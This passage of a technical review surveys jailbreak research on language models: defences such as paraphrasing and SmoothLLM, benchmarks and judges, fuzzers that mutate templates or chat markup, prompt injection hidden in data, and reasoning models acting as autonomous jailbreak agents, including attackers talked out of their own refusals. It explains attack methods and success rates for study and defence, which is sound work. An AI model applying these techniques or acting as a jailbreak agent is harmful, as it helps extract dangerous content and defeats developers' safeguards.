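| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
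| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It made little difference for Alpaca, which complied with 95% of the requests even without the suffix. Alpaca's rate with paraphrasing fell slightly below 95% because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes declined to reword a harmful request.

Rewording the instructions lowered response quality on harmless ones by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and the target model then thanked the user for the information. A milder defence, which splits some words into unusual tokens, reduced GCG's success on Vicuna only to 52% and made the model more likely to comply with plain harmful requests.

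An attacker might bypass a paraphraser by finding an input that makes it output the adversarial string. Jain and colleagues showed that this is possible when the attacker has the paraphraser's weights. Using GCG, they found a text that Llama-2-7B-Chat, acting as the paraphraser, turned into exactly the ten tokens they wanted. They gave one example and didn't carry out the full attack on a protected model.

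Paraphrasing can also weaken readable attacks. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* reports that it generally lowered the attack's success rate, though by different amounts on different models. Some readable prompts evidently depend on their exact wording as well as their meaning.

### SmoothLLM and the majority vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that GCG's suffixes are fragile. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%. The defender doesn't know where a suffix begins, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt:

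1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a random q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge decide which of the responses are jailbreaks.
4. If more than half are, return one of those at random. Otherwise return one of the others.

Suppose each copy independently has a probability p of still producing a jailbreak. The defence fails if more than half of the copies do, and the probability of that is

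P(failure) = Σ_{k > N/2} C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. With ten copies, at least six must produce jailbreaks.

| Chance that one copy still works | Chance that at least six of ten do |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 97% |

The vote makes the likelier outcome for a single copy even more likely. A suffix that survives the changes 20% of the time almost never wins the vote. A readable prompt is more likely to survive, because a reader or a model can follow a story with a few typing errors. If such a prompt survives 80% of the time, a single altered copy would stop it in 20% of cases, but a vote among ten would stop it in only 3%.

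Robey and colleagues also prove a guarantee, which assumes that a suffix fails once k or more of its characters change. Their average prompt for Llama-2 had about 168 characters, including a 96-character suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 5, nearly every copy is harmless, so the outcome of the vote is almost certain. The guarantee doesn't extend to readable prompts, which have no such threshold.

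A later revision of the paper compared defences on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, using ten copies of each prompt and changing 5% of the characters.

| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defence | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR, no defence | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
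| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

Both defences stopped nearly all GCG attacks. The filter did almost nothing against PAIR's readable prompts on Vicuna and little on GPT-4, while SmoothLLM roughly halved their success rate on both models. On GPT-3.5, however, even the filter stopped most PAIR attacks. Robey and colleagues don't explain this result, but PAIR writes new prompts for each target, so the ones that worked on GPT-3.5 may have been less like ordinary text.

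SmoothLLM runs the model N times for every prompt and makes it worse at ordinary tasks. On a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, where guessing scores about 50%, using ten copies with 5% of their characters swapped reduced Llama-2's accuracy from 76.7% to 62.1% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 66.1%. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids most of this loss. As described, though, the variant returns the model's answer to the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. This would let through a suffix that works on the original prompt but fails on the altered copies, so their code presumably does something else.

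*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random typing errors with transformations that preserve the prompt's meaning. It reports a better balance between safety and ordinary performance than other defences in tests with three models and three attacks.

### Attackers that adapt to the defence

Robey and colleagues tried to break their own defence, SmoothLLM. GCG can't compute gradients through SmoothLLM's random character changes and vote, so they attacked a stand-in that changes tokens instead. The resulting suffixes were no more effective against SmoothLLM than ordinary ones. As Carlini and colleagues had argued in June 2023, a poor search can fail even when a successful attack exists, so this result is weak evidence that SmoothLLM is safe.

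Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how misleading such tests can be. They took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods tuned to it and ample computing power. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The defences included added instructions, training on known attacks, separate detectors, and hidden signals meant to reveal tampering, and most were designed to stop prompt injection. The two that mainly address jailbreaks, Circuit Breakers and RPO, failed on 100% and up to 98% of requests respectively. The most resistant detector failed 71% of the time.

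These rates are for a determined attacker, who in some tests could also see a detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against less sophisticated attacks. They did not retest perplexity filters, paraphrasing or SmoothLLM, so their results give no failure rate for those defences. But the early defences had faced the same kind of test as the 12 retested defences, mostly against GCG, and later search methods are considerably stronger than the GCG of 2023.

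### Why the success rates of 2023 don't compare

By early 2024, readers could not tell from the published papers which attack was strongest. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted nine different ways of measuring success across ten of those papers.

The papers used different requests and allowed different numbers of queries and attempts. Even a large set of requests could cover few behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench's 500 or so requests.

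Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates before the judge evaluates its response could also change the measured success rate by up to 30%. Papers had set this number differently or not reported it.

Commercial models also changed between tests. Robey and colleagues repeated Zou and colleagues' transfer experiment about two months after its publication. The success rate of suffixes developed on Vicuna had fallen from 34.5% to 5.6% on GPT-4, most likely because OpenAI had patched the model. On GPT-3.5, it had fallen only from 34.3% to 28.7%. Two papers that both tested "GPT-4" could therefore have attacked different versions of the model.

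### Judges that counted useless answers

The choice of judge probably did the most to inflate the figures. Three benchmark papers from 2024 compared automatic judges with people: *HarmBench*, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues) and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues). In the StrongREJECT paper, people scored responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (a complete jailbreak). The last column shows how far each judge's average score was above the human average on that scale.

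| Judge | Agreement with people, HarmBench | Agreement with people, JailbreakBench | Non-jailbreaks counted as jailbreaks, JailbreakBench | Excess score, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 69.9% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 0.48 |
| PAIR's judging prompt | 88.4% | 90.3% | 10.0% | 0.15 |
| Llama Guard | 66.9% | 72.0% | 9.0% | not tested |
| GPTFuzzer's RoBERTa | 75.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
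| HarmBench's classifier | 93.2% | 78.3% | 26.8% | 0.01 |

Phrase matching, the standard judge for GCG, classified almost two-thirds of JailbreakBench's failed or harmless responses as successful jailbreaks. When Mazeika and colleagues replaced responses with random harmless paragraphs, it classified about 72% of them as successful too. In tests of SmoothLLM, Llama-2 sometimes replied that the question made no sense because the defence had changed too many characters, and phrase matching counted those replies as jailbreaks.

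GPTFuzzer's judge, which had scored 96.2% in its designers' test, matched human judgments only 75.4% of the time on HarmBench's more varied responses. It also accepted about 65% of responses that were harmful but answered a different request. This supports the suspicion that some of GPTFuzzer's reported successes were errors, though it doesn't show how many.

The new judges have a similar weakness. HarmBench's classifier did best in HarmBench's own test, but in JailbreakBench's test it wrongly labelled 26.8% of the non-jailbreaks as jailbreaks. Each of the three papers found that the judge it recommends was the most accurate or close to it, but a judge's accuracy depends on the responses it classifies, and each team chose the responses for its own test.

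Souly and colleagues investigated why so many apparent jailbreaks were worthless. One published attack, which translates requests into Scots Gaelic, had a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4. When they tried to reproduce this result, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent responses. They suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway. They also applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and sent those to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

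### Three benchmarks and what they measure

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 come with a background text, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 110 include an image. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the response length at 512 tokens and had the model always pick the most probable token. They also supplied two judges, one for attackers to use during a search and another for the final score, so that nobody would optimise against the final judge. The separation is incomplete, because the second judge repeated 26 of the 51 errors that the first made on 600 labelled responses.

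They then ran 18 attacks, none of them fuzzers, on 33 models. The table shows success rates on the 200 plain requests. For GPT-4, they transferred GCG's suffixes from open models.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| Human-written templates | 47.5% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 83.4% | 5.2% |
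| GCG | 90.0% | 34.5% | 14.0% | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 89.5% | 0.5% | not tested | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| PAIR | 65.5% | 7.5% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 67.3% | 5.5% | 43.7% | 83.0% | 76.5% |

No attack worked best on every model. GCG was by far the most successful on Llama-2, while PAIR and TAP did better on GPT-4. GPT-4 was less likely to comply with a request placed in one of the human-written templates than with a plain request, probably because OpenAI had trained it to recognise the templates. Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within families of models from 7 to 70 billion weights.

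Some of these rates are far below those first reported. In their designers' tests, AutoDAN succeeded 65.6% of the time on Llama-2 and TAP 90% of the time on GPT-4. The stricter judge and different requests may explain part of the gap. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues also replaced the commercial models that some attacks rely on with the open model Mixtral, which they acknowledge can weaken an attack. Their table compares the attacks on equal terms but is a poor guide to the highest success rate each could achieve.

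The last column shows R2D2, a defence that Mazeika and colleagues designed. During training, GCG keeps updating a pool of 180 attack prompts against the model, and the model learns to refuse them. Jain and colleagues had earlier trained a model on harmful prompts written by people, and GCG still succeeded 95% of the time. R2D2 reduced GCG's success rate to zero but TAP's only from 83.0% to 76.5%. The model became robust to the attack it trained against and to similar ones.

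JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, and its main purpose is to make results reproducible. Chao and colleagues publish the attack prompts, responses and verdicts, and keep a public leaderboard. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, so a defence that refuses everything suspicious will fail on the harmless ones. For example, one harmful request asks for a plan for a charity fraud, and its counterpart asks about businesses that have committed charity fraud.

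Even when papers used the same requests, they could report different success rates for the same attack. PAIR's success rate against GPT-3.5 on JailbreakBench's requests is 51% in the paper that introduced PAIR and 76% in Robey and colleagues' comparison. The difference may come from the judge, since the 51% figure relies on Llama Guard, which misses many jailbreaks.

StrongREJECT has 313 requests and asks how useful the response would be to an attacker. A language model decides whether the target refused and rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

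score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A vague answer with ratings of 2 and 3, which convert to 0.25 and 0.5, scores 0.375. Most earlier judges would have called it a success. HarmBench also counts a clear attempt as a success even if the content is wrong, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure a model's safety training separately from its ability. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure both, so an attack can reasonably score high on one benchmark and low on the other.

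Most of the jailbreaks were much weaker than advertised. On GPT-4o, only two of the 37 tested had an average score above 0.5. PAIR was among the most effective, as was an attack that has a language model write persuasive arguments. GCG worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B. However, an attacker who tried all 37 on each request and kept the best result would have averaged at least 0.95 on all three models.

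### Evaluation since 2024

The scores from these benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe models and attack settings from 2023 and 2024. The requests and defences have stayed in use longer. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standard benchmark. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) tests its attack against defences including a perplexity filter and a six-copy version of SmoothLLM.

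Researchers have become more critical of what a low score means. Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench's requests, but they object to testing a defence on a fixed collection of old attack prompts, because the defence's designers may have fitted it to those prompts. They want each defence tested against attacks designed for it, including attacks by people. Their own competition had more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together broke every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the people, since a task counted as broken if any of them succeeded.

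Nasr and colleagues also checked their automated successes by hand, because they had found that a search can exploit the judge instead of the model.

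## Jailbreak fuzzers after 2023

GPTFuzzer's loop consists of seeds, mutation operators, rules for choosing among them, and a judge. Later fuzzers keep the loop but change some of these parts. Papillon and JBFuzz don't use human-written seeds, TurboFuzzLLM abandons poor templates early, and TriageFuzz rewrites only the words that seem to trigger a refusal. TemplateFuzz mutates the markup around the conversation instead of the user's message.

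### Replacing the old seeds

Human-written templates become less effective as developers train models to refuse them. *JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) shows one that worked on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o. *Papillon* (2024) therefore starts with an empty pool of templates. GPT-3.5 first writes up to ten templates for each question, using one operator that gives the model a role to play and another that sets the question in a fictional scene. Templates that succeed enter the pool. For the remaining questions, the fuzzer adds a third operator, Expand, which takes a template from the pool and gives it a new opening that fits the question.

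The fuzzer's operators specify the kinds of scenario it writes, so it still relies on what people learned from earlier jailbreaks, but it doesn't need a template that already works.

In an ablation on GPT-4, the attack succeeded on 34% of questions with the role-play operator alone, 46% with both scenario operators and 80% with all three. Only the third operator, Expand, starts from a template saved in the pool. Without it, the program keeps sampling new templates and never builds on the ones that worked, so the rise from 46% to 80% is a fair estimate of what the fuzzing loop adds. On GPT-3.5, which was easier to jailbreak, the rise was only from 86% to 90%.

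The first phase matters less. Leaving it out lowered the success rate on GPT-4 from 80% to 74%, a drop that may be due to chance. In another of the paper's tests, the success rate on Gemini Pro fell from 82% to 68% when the budget rose from 100 to 150 queries per question. Extra queries can't make an attack worse, so results must vary considerably between runs.

JBFuzz starts with new seeds that ChatGPT wrote based on two themes that earlier research had found effective. When a mutated seed succeeds, the fuzzer becomes more likely to pick the original seed again, but it doesn't add the mutated version to the pool. Every jailbreak is therefore a single mutation of a seed that ChatGPT wrote. Gohil reports an average success rate of 99% on nine models released between 2023 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The fuzzer needed about seven queries and 60 seconds per question. The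 new seeds probably account for most of this success, since the fuzzer makes so few queries and its pool never grows.

### Abandoning poor templates early

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept GPTFuzzer's workflow in *TURBOFUZZLLM* and looked for wasted queries. GPTFuzzer tries each new template on every question, even if the template fails on all of them. With 200 questions and a budget of 4,000 queries, it can test only 20 templates.

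TurboFuzzLLM tries the questions in random order and stops testing a template after it fails on 10% of them, which is 20 of the 200 questions here. A useless template then uses 20 queries instead of 200. The rule also discards some useful templates. A template that works on 10% of questions has about a 12% chance of failing on all of the first 20, and one that works on 5% has about a 36% chance. The fuzzer can therefore select an abandoned template again later and try it unchanged on the questions it skipped.

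The researchers also added five mutation operators. Two insert fixed text, one adds new material at the end, and two show the rewriting model some successful templates as examples. To choose an operator, the fuzzer keeps a score Q for each combination of operator and original template, and updates it after every use:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (r + γ × best Q)

Here r is the new template's success rate and "best Q" is the highest score of any operator for the same original. The settings were α = 0.4 and γ = 0.1. If an operator has a score of 0.20, the best score is 0.30, and the new template works on half the questions, the operator's score rises to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × (0.50 + 0.03), or about 0.33. The fuzzer usually draws operators with probability proportional to their scores, but sometimes picks one at random.

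On 200 HarmBench requests, TurboFuzzLLM jailbroke GPT-4o on 98% and used 20 queries per success. Ablations show how much each change contributed.

| Version tested on GPT-4o | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full TurboFuzzLLM | 98% | 20 |
| Without the new selection rules | 76% | 26 |
| Without the new operators | 54% | 37 |
| Without early exit or warm-up | 42% | 48 |
| Without early exit only | 31% | 66 |
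| GPTFuzzer | 28% | 73 |

Removing early exit alone hurt performance more than removing both early exit and the warm-up, a first stage that tries the original templates. Without early exit, the warm-up probably uses much of the budget on old templates that no longer work. The 42% figure is therefore a better guide to how much the query savings help.

HarmBench's classifier both guided the search and scored the results. In JailbreakBench's test, it had mislabeled about a quarter of the non-jailbreaks as jailbreaks. It must have mislabeled a much smaller share of GPT-4o's ordinary refusals, because GPTFuzzer, scored by the same classifier, had only 56 successes in about 4,000 queries. But the classifier could still have inflated the 98% by counting more ambiguous responses as jailbreaks.

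The attack also succeeded on 99.5% of requests to R2D2, the defence that had reduced GCG's success to zero. In HarmBench's tests, TAP had succeeded on 76.5% against R2D2. When templates were reused on 100 new questions, the best single template for GPT-4o worked on 69, and at least one of the best five worked on 92.

### Making each attempt faster

JBFuzz saves time rather than queries. It replaces words in the template with synonyms of the same part of speech, much as Alzantot and colleagues did with film reviews in 2018. This produces 389 variants per second, compared with 0.84 when a language model rewrites the template.

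That 460-fold speed-up has a limited effect on total running time. A language model takes about 1.2 seconds to rewrite a prompt, while JBFuzz averages almost nine seconds per query (60 seconds for seven queries). It spends 94% of its running time waiting for the target's response, which a faster mutation operator can't shorten.

### Mutating the words that trigger refusal

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* that most mutations are wasted because only a few words in a prompt trigger the refusal. Their fuzzer, TriageFuzz, finds those words with a surrogate, an open model the attacker runs locally. It scores each token by how much attention it receives from one refusal-related part of the surrogate. A second language model groups the highest-scoring tokens into one to three phrases and rewrites them, changing the surrounding text only to keep it fluent.

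The surrogate also supplies a refusal score s for each complete prompt. The score comes from a simple classifier that the researchers trained to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by the surrogate's activations. If none of the current prompts succeeds, TriageFuzz divides the next round of mutations among them according to

share of prompt i = exp(−s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(−s_j / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the fuzzer favours low scores. Suppose τ is 0.2 and two failed prompts score 0.2 and 0.6. Their shares are 88% and 12%, so out of eight new variants, seven come from the first prompt and one from the second.

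The method works only if the surrogate and the target tend to refuse the same prompts. Chen and colleagues scored a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts on several models and found rank correlations often close to 0.90. Part of this agreement comes simply from separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the two kinds are equally common and every model ranks the harmful prompts above the harmless ones, in random order within each group, the correlation is already 0.75. The fuzzer needs to distinguish between variants of the same harmful request, which is harder.

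The attack results are better evidence. On three models, mutating the selected phrases succeeded more often than mutating random positions at every budget from 10 to 25 queries. Changing the surrogate usually changed success rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points. With 25 queries per question, TriageFuzz succeeded on 84% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and 80.5% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 61.5% and 28% for PAIR. These models date from 2024, and only an automatic classifier of policy violations judged whether attacks succeeded.

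SmoothLLM reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 88% to 70.5% at the same query budget, while a perplexity filter barely changed it on the open models. Query counts exclude computation by the surrogate and rewriting models.

### Different judges

Papillon judges responses in two stages. A RoBERTa classifier, trained in the same way as GPTFuzzer's, first checks whether a response contains harmful material. GPT-3.5 then rates each flagged response from 1 to 10, based partly on whether it answers the question, and a rating of 8 or higher counts as a success. In a check with 30 volunteers, people agreed that all 166 responses rated 8 or higher were jailbreaks.

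With RoBERTa alone, the success rate on GPT-4 was 40% instead of 80%. A stricter judge increases success because a false success ends the search for that question, and GPT-4, which assessed the final results, could then reject it. With the second stage, the search continues until it finds a better result.

JBFuzz's judge turns each response into an embedding and compares it with 7,700 ChatGPT responses that Yu and colleagues had labelled by hand. The judge is 16 times as fast as GPT-4o and was more accurate in Gohil's test. But all the labelled examples come from 2023, so it may do worse on newer models' responses.

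TemplateFuzz went back to matching phrases. Shen and colleagues compared a phrase list with a trained judge, reviewed the disagreements by hand and added phrases until the two agreed more than 90% of the time. On 520 hand-labelled responses, the improved list was right 88.3% of the time and took less than a second, while the trained judge was right 89.4% of the time and took 24 minutes. The list mistook 8.0% of refusals for jailbreaks, compared with 2.5% for the judge. When an attack gets five attempts and the model refuses them all, the list will still report a success about 34% of the time if the errors are independent.

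### Mutating the markup

TemplateFuzz mutates five parts of the chat template, the markup that chat software puts around a conversation: the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the record of earlier messages, the role labels, the delimiters between messages, and the cue for the response. Damaged markup can make a model incoherent, so the fuzzer also tests each variant on 1,140 general-knowledge questions. It scores a mutation rule by

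0.2 × average attack success + 0.8 × average accuracy

and adds a bonus for rules it has rarely used, as UCB does for seeds.

Across twelve open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the average top-5 success rate on AdvBench's 520 requests was 98.2%, and the best single template averaged 90.5%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only 1.1%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, no single kind of mutation had a top-1 rate above 60.4%, while all five together reached 95.6%. Random search with the same mutations reached 74.0%.

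These figures assume that the attacker controls the chat template. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer does, but an ordinary user of a hosted chat service doesn't. GPTFuzzer needs much less access. An attacker who controls the template can write the beginning of the model's response directly, whereas GCG has to search for a suffix that produces a similar opening. Someone running an open model also has its weights and could retrain it to stop refusing. The 98.2% figure shows that safety training depends heavily on familiar markup, but it doesn't predict how often the attack would work on a commercial service.

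Shen and colleagues tested five commercial models separately. They couldn't change the real templates, so they put text imitating mutated markup in the user's message. On 100 AdvBench requests, the top-5 success rate ranged from 80% on GPT-4 to 100% on Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The best single template also worked every time on DeepSeek-Reasoner, but only 40% (Qwen-Plus) to 69% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the time on the other four models. The top-1 average was 63%, well below the rate on open models. The experiment didn't compare the attack with any other, so it can't show how much of the success came from the imitation markup. Shen and colleagues suggest two defences, training models with varied templates and detecting imitation markup in users' messages.

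### Were the comparisons with GPTFuzzer fair?

Four of the new fuzzers have published comparisons with GPTFuzzer, under very different conditions.

| New fuzzer | Target | Budget | GPTFuzzer | New fuzzer's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papillon | GPT-4 | 100 queries per question | 22% | 80% |
| TurboFuzzLLM | GPT-4o | 4,000 queries for 200 questions | 28% | 98% |
| TriageFuzz | GPT-4o | 25 queries per question | 5% | 84% |
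| TemplateFuzz | Twelve open models | 100 templates | 89.1% (top-5) | 98.2% (top-5) |

The TurboFuzzLLM comparison is the fairest. Goel and colleagues gave GPTFuzzer the same rewriting model, judge and budget as TurboFuzzLLM, and added their engineering improvements to it, including one that stops testing a question once it has been jailbroken. GPTFuzzer could still find jailbreaks for GPT-4o, but it needed five times the budget to reach a 69% success rate.

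The test of TriageFuzz put GPTFuzzer at a disadvantage. It allowed 25 queries per question, too few for GPTFuzzer to try even a third of its 77 original templates. GPTFuzzer was also designed to find templates that work on many questions, which a test with a small budget for each question doesn't measure. PAIR is a better comparison because, like TriageFuzz, it works on one question at a time.

Papillon's lead is probably exaggerated too. Its paper doesn't make clear whether GPTFuzzer also used the two-stage judge during its search. If GPTFuzzer used only RoBERTa, its 22% should be compared with the 40% Papillon reached with the same judge. The other attacks also did surprisingly badly in Papillon's tests. TAP succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-4 and PAIR on 12%, while HarmBench had measured 43.7% and 38.5% on the same version of the model. The questions and settings differed, but gaps this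 large suggest that Papillon's tests understated how well the competing attacks can perform.

In TemplateFuzz's tests, the attacks had different access to the model, and GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM could change only the user's message. GPTFuzzer beat TurboFuzzLLM by 89.1% to 83.9%, reversing Goel and colleagues' result. This is probably because Shen and colleagues limited the number of templates rather than queries. TurboFuzzLLM's main advantage is that it abandons poor templates after few queries, which doesn't help when every template counts equally toward the limit. When Shen and colleagues instead allowed 100 queries per question on Llama-2, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 33 of 50 questions and GPTFuzzer on 15.

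### Instructions hidden in data

TemplateFuzz's attack on commercial models is a form of prompt injection, because it puts text in a message that the model may process as if it were part of the conversation's structure. The danger is greater when the model is an agent that reads emails or web pages and acts on them, because the injected text can then come from a stranger and the user may never see it.

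A fuzzer needs few changes to search for such text. The seed is a passage hidden in a document, and the oracle can check what the agent did instead of interpreting what it wrote. Suppose an agent summarises recipes, and one recipe contains a hidden instruction to add pineapples to the user's shopping list. The oracle only has to check whether pineapples were added to the list. This check is almost as clear as detecting a crash, so it avoids many of the errors that judges make with harmful answers.

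Gradient searches did well at this task in the tests in *Claudini*. A fuzzer would have to work without gradients, and each attempt could take longer because an agent may need many steps to reach the hidden text.

### Fuzzers as regression tests

In regression testing, software developers save the inputs that exposed bugs and rerun them after each change to check that the bugs haven't returned. Jailbreak templates suit this well because a developer can combine a saved template with any set of questions. Goel and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built TurboFuzzLLM to produce large sets of attack prompts for finding weaknesses and improving defences.

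The researchers collected 1,171 successful attack prompts, paired each with a safe response and trained Gemma 7B on the pairs. They then replayed the saved templates on 100 questions and also ran the fuzzer again from the start.

| Test of Gemma 7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Saved templates, best one | 75% | 16% |
| Saved templates, best five | 98% | 30% |
| Saved templates, all | 100% | 35% |
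| New fuzzing run | 100% | 26% |

The replay makes the repair look more effective than it was, because 971 of the training prompts came from the same templates and the same 100 questions. The model had therefore already seen many of the test prompts with the correct response. Even so, for 35% of the questions, at least one saved template still worked. The new run is more informative because the fuzzer could look for new templates, although it also reused questions from the training data. The fuzzer needed 76 queries per success instead of 7, but it still found 26 templates that worked at least once, compared with 30 before. The researchers don't report whether the trained model also refused more harmless requests.

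A developer needs to replay saved templates and also search for new ones. Replaying takes little compute and shows whether an old weakness has returned, but a model can learn to recognise the saved templates and remain vulnerable to others. Unlike an ordinary regression test, which passes or fails, these tests require the developer to compare success rates over repeated runs, because responses can vary at random.

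### The search for a coverage measure

None of these fuzzers has a real equivalent of code coverage. Gohil points out that software fuzzers get quick feedback from instructions inserted into the program, and that nothing similar exists for a model that returns only text. JBFuzz, GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM learn mainly from successes. TurboFuzzLLM found 38 working templates on GPT-4o, compared with GPTFuzzer's 8, but these counts don't measure coverage because many templates may exploit the same weakness.

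TriageFuzz comes closest to AFL because it can also build on inputs that haven't succeeded yet. But AFL favours inputs that cause new behaviour, while TriageFuzz favours those with low refusal scores, so a prompt that exposes an unfamiliar weakness isn't favoured unless it also lowers the score. The score comes from the surrogate model, so it can't reflect behaviour that only the target model has.

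Developers, who have access to a model's internal activations, could also base a coverage measure on the activations that Zhou and colleagues used to detect jailbreaks. To be useful, such a measure would have to help a fuzzer find more distinct weaknesses than a success-guided fuzzer finds with the same number of queries. Neuron coverage has a poor record with image classifiers, which is a reason for caution.

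## Reasoning models as attackers and layered safeguards, 2025 to 2026

The attacks described so far depend on a program that runs the search. In PAIR, for example, the program decides what the attacking model sees and how many attempts it gets. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, can do much of this planning themselves. In 2025, researchers tested whether such models could carry out an attack from written instructions. Meanwhile, developers were adding safeguards around models they had already trained to refuse harmful requests.

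### Four attackers and nine targets

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026, *Nature Communications*) used four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker received a harmful request and instructions to get another model to comply with it. It then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. Unlike PAIR's targets, these models received the whole conversation, so an attacker could work up to its request gradually.

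The experiment used 70 requests and produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and the top score required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. On a sample of 100 replies, the three researchers' scores agreed closely with the models' average.

The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%. This is the share of requests that drew a top-scoring reply at least once, or 68 out of 70. Each request had 36 conversations in which to succeed, one for every pairing of attacker and target. Even a weak attack can reach a high rate with that many chances. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

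1 − 0.9^36 ≈ 0.98

The real conversations weren't independent or equally likely to succeed, but the success rate for single replies was low, ranging from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for requests about cybercrime. Those figures understate how often whole conversations succeeded, because attackers often started with harmless messages and some stopped once they had an answer.

Success rates also differed widely between targets, which the overall rate does not show. The table covers seven of the nine targets and counts a request as successful if any of the four attackers obtained a top-scoring reply.

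| Target | Requests that succeeded at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 of 70 | 90.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 of 70 | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 70 | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 24 of 70 | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 of 70 | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 of 70 | 2.86% |

The attackers' success rates varied just as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43% and Qwen3 on only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak.

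Two control experiments tested what caused the successes. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even the most compliant target gave a top-scoring reply to only 4.28% of them, so the conversations mattered. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers, as the attacker on some of the requests, only 4 of 900 replies received the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential, but they tested only one attacker without it, and Qwen3's failure shows that reasoning isn't sufficient.

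It is also debatable how much of the planning the attackers did themselves. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not work. The successful instructions, which the researchers refined in extensive pretests and did not publish, explained how to respond to the target's refusals and suggested ways to persuade it. The attackers mostly kept to those suggestions. The method needs no search program, but someone still has to write good instructions.

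A simple defence worked well in a small test. The researchers ended every message to the target with a fixed reminder to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for something harmful. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 replies then received the top score. The researchers didn't measure whether the reminder also made the targets refuse harmless requests.

### J2 and the value of failed attempts

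Researchers at the data company Scale AI had published a similar attack a year earlier. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, first had to overcome the attacker's own refusal training, since most commercial models decline to help with jailbreaking. An experienced tester wrote one conversation that persuaded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help, and the same conversation worked on most of the other models they tried. They call the resulting attackers J2. Each attacker works in cycles:

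1. It plans an approach to the request.
2. It holds a conversation of several turns with the target.
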